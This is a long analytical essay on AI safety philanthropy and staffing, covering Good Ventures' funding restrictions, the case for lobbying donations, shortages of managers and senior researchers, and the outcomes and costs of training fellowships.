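Todd guessed that the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million and allocated more than $19 million, but gaps remained. Lightcone had a major shortfall, and Non-Trivial, which worked with high-school students, was $1 million short. One contributor to a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding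 due to the Good Ventures ...*, speculatively estimated that the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments.

People disagreed about how much right-leaning work Good Ventures had ruled out. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, and another contributor replied that this was false. Others pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center and the American Conservative Union, but those were for immigration and criminal justice. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that the exclusion was far narrower than Habryka claimed, and that its boundaries were fuzzy and might shift.

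In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case. Lightcone's position also improved. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform on which several donors could choose and share grants. Moskovitz expected to put about $5 million into its first round, and Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Most of that money would go to other organisations, and Lightcone would charge a 3 per cent fee.

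Habryka had earlier complained that Open Philanthropy declined to support his work on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built partly to bring in more large donors. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He said he had thought the field was gaining a wider range of donors when FTX appeared.

Even in 2025, most AI safety funding came through one organisation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety that year, out of some $554 million from all the funders it lists. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors, came next with $60 million. The totals count some money twice, and not all of Coefficient Giving's money came from Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving's staff still chose around 70 per cent of the grants by value.

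### Why another donor's dollar might do more

In October 2025, shortly before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy asked other donors to join it in funding AI safety. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organization could typically direct them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, meaning the grants that only just qualified for funding.

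The appeal gave four reasons. Good Ventures turned down some excellent projects. Policy groups needed donors who suited their politics or country, so a European group benefited from European funders. A dominant funder was bound to have blind spots. The whole field was also underfunded, with philanthropists giving about 20 times as much to limit climate change.

Some of these reasons cannot explain the estimate. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' own last dollar is also worth more, so the ratio stays the same. Open Philanthropy also cannot recommend a project it has overlooked. The estimate must depend mainly on projects that Good Ventures would not fund and on groups that needed money from someone else.

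Many of the best grantees wanted only a minority of their income to come from any single source. A dollar from another donor could therefore allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar of its own. Suppose a group does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar produces 1.5 units of good, and the Good Ventures dollar adds 0.5 by moving from a use worth 1 unit to one worth 1.5, for a total gain of 2. If the group is three times as effective, the gain is 3 plus 2, or 5. If it is no better than the marginal grant, the match adds nothing.

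So a ratio of two to five does not require extraordinary projects. But the appeal gives no calculation for it, so the figure is best treated as Open Philanthropy's judgement. Open Philanthropy had seen many proposals, but it also had an incentive to be optimistic because it wanted to attract donors.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) still called a lack of staff to spend its money the organization's main limit a year later. Even so, a funder in this position has reason to seek more money from donors with different restrictions, because they can pay for things that Good Ventures' money cannot. Suppose a grantmaker investigates ten proposals and finds eight that Good Ventures will fund and two good ones that it won't. Another donor can pay for those two with little further investigation, while an extra billion from Good Ventures would not help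 them.

Donors who do their own research also help the field assess more grants. Todd suggested that they look for new organisations needing less than $250,000, individual researchers and urgent projects, all of which Open Philanthropy could easily miss, and refer the promising ones to other funders. Open Philanthropy was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting technical research while Open Philanthropy itself was slow to expand.

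Advising donors also takes staff time. Open Philanthropy offered tailored lists of grants to anyone giving at least $250,000 a year, and its partnerships team grew from two people to ten. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, though that figure covers all its causes, not just AI safety. This was a good use of staff if the extra money reached projects that Good Ventures could not support, rather than grants it would have made anyway.

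### The shortage of money for advocacy

Political advocacy had the clearest remaining shortage of money, partly because of American tax law. Donors to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and must not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its primary purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations may fund a 501(c)(4) only for non-partisan work and must supervise the spending more closely, so many avoid such grants.

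In the autumn of 2025, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* listed several groups seeking money, including the Secure AI Project, PauseAI US and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The 2026 essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argued that research charities had plenty of money and that individuals should stop giving to them and fund lobbying. Its reasoning was that companies can ignore a safety technique that slows them down unless the law makes them use it.

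The essay compared the $310,000 the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with the more than $105 million spent by 11 large technology companies. This comparison overstates the gap, because the companies lobby on many subjects besides AI safety and the Action Fund was not the only group on its side. Still, OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, nearly ten times as much as the Action Fund. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports safety legislation. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed heavily by OpenAI's president, had $125 million.

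The essay also showed what a donor loses by giving up the tax deduction. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct all but the first $25,000. At a rate of 35 per cent this saves $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give only $658,750 to lobbying, and each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charitable gift. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 would get no federal deduction, and so would lose nothing by switching. The calculation is different for donors who give shares.

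Lobbying is much harder to judge by that standard. The essay's examples were mostly industry victories, such as the veto of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 and the defeat of export restrictions that Nvidia had lobbied against. They suggest that lobbying matters, but they don't show how much another $1 million would achieve for the side with less money and fewer allies in government. Research and law also depend on each other, since requiring a safety method by law is useful only if the method works.

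One reader also challenged the author's count of policy grants. The author had searched the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three. The reader named several more of over $1 million, including grants to the research groups GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. All of these went to charities, so they did not contradict the author's point about lobbying. The author had found one notable exception to that point, a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

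Another reader thought the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than the legal form. Charities such as PauseAI and Palisade also campaigned and were short of money, because most large funders disliked such advocacy. If so, donors' preferences are the main obstacle, and tax law only makes it worse. A British reader with five or six years' experience of lobbying and advocacy had found almost no AI safety jobs to apply for, which fits a shortage of money. But another reader suspected that the movement lacked excellent policy people.

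Another drawback is secrecy. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026), an article in the AI news site Transformer, criticised the use of 501(c)(4)s to pass money to super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors, so voters may never learn who provided the money.

### Do researchers prefer to fund research?

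The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, closed in 2025 after several funders turned it down. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames the group's mistakes, including in hiring, and funders who set the bar for advocacy too high. The group's former head made a broader complaint in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series. The series estimates that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the main grantmaking teams had nearly four people with academic-style backgrounds for every one with political advocacy experience. A check of staff profiles at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, found nobody who had made grants at a philanthropy outside effective altruism.

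According to the series, such people find research easier to appreciate, and their informal methods don't correct for this. The series recommended hiring grantmakers with political experience and scoring applications against written criteria.

The staffing figures are consistent with bias but don't prove it. Funders who hire from a field with three researchers for every advocate will end up with roughly that mix, whatever they think of advocacy. The author had also just lost funding, and personally classified people's backgrounds from public profiles. A better test would compare how grantmakers from both backgrounds score the same proposals. Still, the complaint is more plausible because Open Philanthropy admitted that its technical request favoured areas its assessors knew.

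Open Philanthropy had explained its refusal differently. Its letter to the group praised the staff's thinking on policy but doubted their political skill. It also said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4)s, because political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction made donors scarce. It added that several groups were doing great work and there was not enough money for them all. If money was the real limit, even a grantmaking team of former lobbyists would have had to refuse good applicants.

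One grantmaker objected to written criteria because advocates scored on meetings with Congress might arrange hundreds of useless ones. The former head replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings. This seems a fair answer to that objection, and applicants would at least have learned what to improve if funders had written down their reasons. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. That may improve its judgement of political projects, but Good Ventures still decides which of them it is willing to fund.

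## 2024 to 2026: safety organisations cannot find enough experienced staff

More money for technical research helps only if employers can find people to hire with it. In the winter and spring of 2024, staff at the training programme MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts to learn whom employers wanted and to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and that even there skill in managing people often mattered more than original ideas.

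The report divides researchers into three types. Connectors think up new theories and research programmes. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects, or by communicating. Employers of different kinds had different preferences:

| Employer or setting | First preference | Second preference |
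|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted another Connector, because most small organisations existed to pursue their founder's ideas. But many applicants to MATS and similar programmes were inexperienced Connectors.

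The smallest organisations were generally short of money, and their founders could manage the few staff they had. By the time an organisation had about 20 staff, it badly needed managers. A member of the MATS team estimated in the comments that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, added that a manager was its most important vacancy. It wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, was good at managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's research. About 18 months later Ryan Kidd of MATS, who had edited the report, told the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the easiest gain for people building up the field.

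These interviews are better evidence about AI safety than the leader surveys of 2017 to 2019, because nearly all the questions concerned technical safety work. But MATS did not publish how many posts were vacant or for how long, and it asked mainly about existing organisations. One reader compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants, because the Connectors whom employers turned away might have founded new organisations.

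### Why trained juniors go unhired

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held another 23 interviews, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who conducted them, chose organisations from across the field, including AI companies, charities, think tanks and government bodies. He called the result a synthesis of impressions, and he had less material on policy jobs than on technical ones.

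The shortage he found begins with supervision. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Once its senior staff have no time left, an organisation can't make good use of another junior who needs help, even if it has the money to hire one. So it looks for people who can choose their own problems and work alone from the start. Few newly trained researchers can, so many stay unhired. Without a supervised job, they are also less likely to become the senior researchers the field lacks.

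The same pressure makes employers cautious about whom they trust. Teichman found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. A three-month fellowship project was often too short to show whether someone who worked well under close supervision could also work independently. Some employers wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts.

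BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from research, policy and communications employers. These employers wanted people who could lead work without help and who cared about AI risk. BlueDot and MATS run training programmes, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage of people. But the shortage they found is awkward for them, since most of their trainees are not the experienced staff employers wanted.

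Suppose a hypothetical field has 100 mentors, who each supervise five juniors for five years. About 100 juniors finish each year, which frees 100 places. If one in ten of them becomes a mentor, the ten new mentors add 50 places, so the field can take 150 new juniors. If training programmes produce 300 people a year, half will not find a job. But if half of the finishing juniors became mentors, there would be 350 places, enough for all 300.

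The shortage may not last long. That depends on how many researchers stay in the field and are willing and able to supervise others, which neither set of MATS interviews measures. Funders could pay for management training or make supervising as well rewarded as research, which might relieve the shortage more than adding places for beginners.

### Do AI agents reduce the need for juniors?

Teichman's interviewees expected AI agents, which carry out programming or research tasks with little help, to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies said the way they worked had already changed completely in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors tended to accept the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later.

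In late 2025 technical employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents took over routine experiments. In early 2024 few employers had shown any interest in hiring Connectors. Teichman said in a reply to a reader that AI companies were now looking for people between the two types, or at least for Iterators with exceptional judgement about which research was worth doing.

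These are employers' reports and predictions, and they do not measure how many junior jobs agents have replaced. Teichman had not formally checked how well the 2024 forecasts had held up, though he thought they were broadly right. Agents have improved quickly since his interviews, so the change could come sooner than employers expected.

AI agents may also make the mentoring problem worse. A senior researcher who can direct several agents has less reason to spend time teaching juniors, and an organisation that stops hiring juniors will have fewer people to promote later. This will matter less if AI can soon do senior researchers' work too.

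### Which posts stay empty

In late April 2026 an author new to the field collected what people had written about hiring and training in AI safety over roughly the previous three years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports shortages in most kinds of work, including grantmaking, but the evidence varies a great deal from one kind to another:

| Post | Reported difficulty | Evidence |
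|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Particularly hard to find | Interviews by MATS and BlueDot |
| Security specialists | Nearly half of the AI-company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills | An analysis of advertisements and a 2023 survey |
| Policy staff with technical knowledge | In high demand, as were experienced political operators | Unpublished data |
| Senior operations staff | Among the hardest posts to fill | Five unpublished interviews and other unpublished data |
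| Leaders | A few organisations had searched for a long time | Anecdote |
| Founders | Possibly too few | No solid evidence |

Zurek had been in the field for only four months and warned that much of the material came from a few sources, especially MATS. The review therefore adds little independent support for the shortage of research managers. It is more useful for showing how little anyone had published about the other roles.

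The figure for security comes from real job advertisements, but these show only that employers want staff, and the jobs may be filled within a month. Few programmes trained people for security work. Zurek thought more programmes would be valuable, but was unsure how demand for staff would change now that Anthropic's model Mythos was so capable at cybersecurity.

Policy jobs may require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold the right citizenship or security clearance, or have a law or policy degree. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates also do not know how government works, and thought that people learned this mainly by working in it. The most thorough public account of what policy employers wanted dated from 2023, before much of the field's growth.

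Zurek writes that organisations can usually hire operations specialists such as accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but that people who run programmes or look after staff need to know it. The scarcest were heads of operations and chiefs of staff. A good one might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, so an empty post could delay many other hires. Employers wanted someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly found committed juniors and experienced people with no particular interest in AI safety.

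Vacancy records would not show part of the shortage of leaders. If a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post then looks filled, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and possibly a poor manager. Zurek found even less evidence about founders. Several incubators support new organisations, but none had reported a lack of promising applicants. The incubators tend to want people with a reputation in the field, which people usually earn through research, so they may overlook applicants who would be better at running an organisation.

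### Competition from AI companies

Safety charities recruit from the same pool as companies that can pay far more. BlueDot's hiring managers worked at organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which couldn't match salaries at big technology companies and so looked for people with motives besides pay. Heath wrote in *Tales from the AI hiring frenzy* that hiring was also harder than ever for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

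Differences in pay within the field matter too. According to Zurek, technical jobs usually pay better than jobs running courses or fellowships, which is one reason most organisers of university AI safety groups still hope to become researchers. Running a safety organisation also brings little extra reward over research, despite the added risk and responsibility, whereas in most industries people compete to become the boss, partly because it pays more.

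None of these sources reports how many candidates turned down a safety charity for an AI company, or what difference in pay would have changed their minds. A researcher who joins a company's safety team may still do useful safety work there, in which case the field has not lost them. The field does lose if that person would have supervised several junior staff at the charity, or done work that a company has little reason to pay for, such as arguing for stricter regulation of AI companies.

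### What leaders said they needed

In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund effective altruism's central organisations. The survey was a sequel to those of the previous decade. Its results cover the whole movement, including animal welfare and global health, and the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their knowledge of funding and public image. Attendees rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, technical skills generally scored lower, and philosophical training came last at 3.0.

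The survey also improved on the 2018 question about losing a colleague for three years. It asked how much compensation an organisation would need to hire its second choice instead of its first, or to leave the post empty. The average answers were:

| | Second choice instead of first | Nobody instead of first |
|---|---|---|
| Junior post | $88,737 | $272,222 |
| Senior post | $455,278 | $1,450,000 |

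On these averages, the second-choice hire is worth about two-thirds as much as the first. The median value of a junior second-choice hire, compared with leaving the post empty, was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of hiring them. If so, hiring them would often not be worthwhile. But respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult.

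The same leaders also wanted money. Their organisations could together use another $86.25 million over the following year before an extra dollar became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time of the survey. The survey is good evidence that leaders valued managers highly, but not that their organisations had all the money they could use.

A more direct statement came from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on AI and other threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them allowed their answers to be published. The published summary lists, among the points of broad agreement, that AI safety was limited by a shortage of people, not money. This claim came from memos that attendees had written for the event. The survey did not cover the question, and asked instead about the level of risk, when advanced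 AI would arrive, and which problems deserved more resources. The organisers did not say how many memos agreed or disagreed with the claim. An AI model wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked its claims.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and extinction risk. An organiser accepted that the event selected for people concerned about such risks, but thought the memos had less effect than the critic implied, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

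The reply is reasonable for the survey, whose respondents disagreed widely about the risks, but weaker for the statement about people and money. Memo writers choose what to discuss. Most people at such a meeting are in a position to hire or fund others, and nobody was there to represent applicants who could not find work.

In the survey, 58 respondents each picked up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while only 15 per cent picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. This suggests that leaders wanted people for advocacy and policy more than for technical research, so a general shortage of people is a poor reason to train more technical researchers.

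### Experienced people who could not get in

Some applicants had the years of experience that employers said they wanted. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes a freelance web designer and developer's attempt to move into the field. Over about six months, the designer redesigned websites for two safety projects without pay, took courses, attended a conference and consulted careers advisers, while earning a living from commercial work. Everyone said the field needed the designer's skills, but by June the designer had only promising leads and no paid contract.

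One common piece of advice was to write publicly about AI safety. The designer doubted that this was a good use of time for people whose work did not involve writing. Someone trying to hire generalists agreed, and thought applicants should instead show they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do. Another commenter thought such expectations proved there were too many applicants and too little money and demand.

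In 2026 interviews, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described similar problems. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others had interviewers who could not interpret their previous careers, or came across job titles that meant nothing outside the field. Seven reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. Many of the 18 were recruited through an earlier article about barriers to entry, so the group probably includes more frustrated applicants than usual.

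Employers gave mixed accounts. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, while another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Large numbers of applicants are even weaker evidence of a surplus than they were in 2019, because AI tools now make it easy to send a polished application for almost any job.

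### Are employers' standards to blame?

Employers might be causing the shortage by demanding too much or choosing badly. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money did not create more jobs if their problems were so urgent. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that people with excellent credentials often lacked the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job required. Many organisations also had too few managers to take on more staff.

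Nick objected that when technology companies suddenly needed more staff during the Covid pandemic, they hired people who were not yet a perfect fit and trained them. If management was the limit, Nick argued, funders should be paying for middle managers and training. This objection is consistent with Barnes and with Teichman's account of the mentoring shortage, but it raises the question of why organisations have treated the shortage as fixed when they could spend some of their money on ending it.

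Another commenter, Alex Parry, thought that employers gave too much weight to experience inside effective altruism, so that someone with two years of it could beat a candidate who had held a much more responsible job elsewhere. Parry based this on conversations with mid-career applicants, who see only their own side of a rejection. The claim can be tested, because if it is true, outsiders should do well when employers give them a chance.

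Some evidence suggests that managers can move into AI safety from other fields. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* found that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety. Google DeepMind had also made management jobs less demanding by separating people management from research leadership. In another set of interviews in 2026, one organisation said it had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. Within weeks, it said, that person had learned enough to do the job, and they made the organisation much more efficient.

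People disagreed about how much newcomers need to know. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that a week's reading and a weekend workshop would give mid-career professionals a reasonable grounding. It recommends directly inviting people with strong records, because few established professionals will leave a secure job for a three-month fellowship with no post at the end. A sceptical commenter thought the difficulty of getting in might usefully select for commitment, though it would also exclude committed people with families to support.

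Zurek was stricter about people who run field-building programmes, holding that even juniors needed a deep understanding of the risks and a wide network, and that there were almost no pools of such people outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that people with such experience existed but were hard to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and suggested that the field might be looking in the wrong places. If so, the shortage is partly a recruitment problem, which organisations can address.

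Employers may also be worse at choosing candidates than they think. Ball wrote *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025) after applying for about 25 jobs across effective altruism, each of which drew hundreds of applicants. Ball questioned whether the people hired were good enough to justify months of searching. One commenter defended long searches by citing the gap between first and second choices in the 2024 survey. Another, Jason, replied that an employer who believed those figures would rather have the first choice working about two-thirds of the time than the second choice working full time for the same pay.

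Jason also compared hiring with the SAT, the American university entrance test. On one section, scored from 200 to 800, the difference between two people's scores had a standard error of 40 to 45 points. Even a long and carefully designed test therefore could not reliably identify the best candidate in a large group of good ones, and a hiring round with a few work tests and subjective marking is unlikely to do better.

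High standards and poor recruitment probably explain a good part of the shortage in management and operations, where there are capable people outside the field and some have done well after moving into it. They explain less of the shortage of research leaders. MATS found in 2024 that organisations could almost never hire Connectors from the general workforce, because people learned to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time. Lowering standards for junior researchers would not have helped much either while nobody had time to supervise them.

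Better records could narrow the disagreement. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggested looking at how much the field spends on each kind of role, which might reveal more than asking organisations about their current difficulties. It would also be useful to know how often employers have to readvertise a job. A careers charity for animal advocacy counted this for about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024, and one of its staff described the results in a reply to Ball. Employers had readvertised 18 per cent of the roughly 380 jobs the charity considered high-impact, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the charity classed jobs as high-impact partly on the basis of known skill shortages. A similar count for AI safety, sorted by type of post and salary, would be a better guide to what to train people for than more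 interviews with employers.

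## What the recruitment and training money produced

Stephen McAleese estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, from about 400 to about 1,100. In his estimates, the number doing technical work grew from 300 to 600, and the number doing other work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* relies on these estimates to describe the field's growth.

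McAleese listed every organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others, and some of its estimates are too low while others are too high. It shows ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though a member of the centre counted about 18. The same member thought the total was too low, because many university researchers work on safety without calling it that and because many Chinese groups were missing. The list shows 25 people at a research centre at Cambridge, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a safety group, appears twice. Coverage of companies is also uneven, as the non-technical list includes staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

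MATS paid for a fuller count in the spring of 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by the contractor who did the work, explains why such counts are hard. People with positions at several organisations could be counted more than once, while contractors may not be counted at all. One programme for young researchers spends perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort on AI. The contractor expected MATS to publish the totals later in the year.

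Even a perfect count would not show how much of the growth the programmes caused. About 135 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count worked at British, American and European government bodies set up in 2023 or 2024, which used public money to create jobs. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to the public attention that followed large language models, but thinks the field would have grown much less without recruitment and training.

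### More than 2,000 fellows a year

Fellowships are now the main route into technical work, and they typically provide a mentor and a stipend for a few months of research. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others would be trained in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 for research fellowships without naming a source, so it may be repeating that estimate. Its author, Zurek, guessed that governance and policy programmes train a few hundred people a year.

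One year's fellows would therefore outnumber everyone in McAleese's 2025 count two to one. But many fellows are students or take part alongside other work, and some are counted more than once. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent of the fellows had done at least one other fellowship.

Zurek's own unpublished research also put the acceptance rate at many fellowships below 3 per cent. Later figures suggest that only the most competitive are this selective. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites a guide from May that gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and about 20 per cent for part-time remote ones. Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or 5.5 per cent, for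 its summer 2026 cohort.

Such rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. In practice the same people tend to do well everywhere, so strong applicants have a better chance than that and the rest have a worse one.

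Many programmes also left places unfilled, according to Zurek. If they had run out of suitable applicants, money for more places would achieve little. But programmes with thousands of applications can spend only a few minutes on each, and may be rejecting people who would have done well. Zurek suggested remedies that would cost far less than starting another fellowship, such as telling people when they had narrowly missed a place and letting them go straight to the second round of a similar programme.

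### Where the alumni went

MATS reports that 80 per cent of people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded an AI safety organisation. In 2024, 72 people, or 46 per cent of the first four cohorts, answered an earlier MATS survey about what they were doing. Of those who answered, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

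Adding the two groups gives 78 per cent, but they were in very different positions. Independent researchers often depended on the small grants that had become scarce in 2023. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Non-respondents may have done less well than respondents. In the worst case, where none of them stayed in the field, the share would have been 36 per cent. The true share is probably much closer to 78, but the survey cannot show how much closer.

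A second survey, which MATS (2026) analysed, had 123 replies and the same weakness. MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its figures are also inconsistent. In the text, 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but in the table the share is at least 83 per cent in every cohort.

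Clay used profiles of alumni, which avoids the problem of people ignoring surveys. He also estimated that around 80 per cent of alumni stayed in AI safety, but he extracted the data with AI tools, had no formal definition of working in the field, and described the results as a rough guide. A third of the profiles were from MATS, which partly explains why his figure agrees with MATS's own. Eleven per cent of the alumni had gone on to another fellowship, which one reader thought reasonable because some people need six months to change career and others three.

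BlueDot Impact's introductory courses had reached more than 7,000 people by 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them had full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. If McAleese's count were right and used the same definition, almost everyone in the field in 2025 would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is much larger than his count or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job, and probably both are true.

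### The cost of one more worker

None of these percentages shows how many people a programme added to the field. That depends also on how many would have entered it anyway:

**cost per additional worker = cost per participant ÷ (share who enter the field × share of those entrants who would not have entered otherwise)**

Suppose a fellowship costs $40,000 per participant, 80 per cent of participants enter the field, and 25 per cent of those would not have done so without it. Each additional worker then costs $40,000 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25), or $200,000. If the last share is 50 per cent, the cost falls to $100,000, and if it is 10 per cent, the cost rises to $500,000. The $40,000 figure is plausible but perhaps low. Larkin lists MATS's current support as a stipend of $1,250 a week and computing worth $2,000 a week, which comes to $39,000 over 12 weeks before housing, meals and staff.

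A high share of alumni working in the field can even be a bad sign, because a programme that admits only people already determined to work on AI safety will keep nearly all of them but change few careers. Zurek points out that less committed participants are more likely to leave, but that a programme can make more difference to those who stay. Suppose another fellowship sends only 40 per cent of its participants into the field, but 60 per cent of those would not have entered otherwise. It adds 24 workers per 100 participants, compared with 20 for the fellowship in the first example.

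The most careful published estimate of how many people became researchers because of a training programme covers AI Safety Camp, where small teams work part-time on a research project. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, traced 101 people from three camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published nothing on AI before the camp but did so afterwards. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have done so.

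BlueDot made a similar estimate for its 2022 alignment course by comparing people's career plans when they applied with their jobs in early 2024. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. BlueDot thought most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course.

| Programme | Cost per participant | Additional workers per 100 participants | Cost per additional worker |
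|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative fellowship | $40,000 | 20 | $200,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | 5 to 10 | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| BlueDot's 2022 course, if all 20 count | £440 | 6 | about £7,500 |

The low costs of the two real programmes cover only an early step. Many of their graduates needed a fellowship or a grant before anyone would employ them, which added to the cost. Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's cost with the $53,000 a year that the LTFF typically paid people to improve their skills, and with about $80,000 a year to support a researcher. They tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly better value than funding a typical existing project, unless the field was short of money. The camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were former participants, though Holton worked independently.

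Neither estimate had a comparison group. People often apply to a camp because they are already about to publish, so someone who first publishes afterwards may have done so anyway. On the other hand, BlueDot's method does not count any effect on the 85 people who already wanted to enter the field, some of whom might otherwise have given up. Programmes can also bring a career forward, and a worker who enters two years early adds only two years of work to the field.

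MATS could produce much better evidence by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. In 2026 about 600 applicants on its main research track reached the last stage of selection, where mentors ranked their applicants and put some on waiting lists. The surveys so far have followed only participants.

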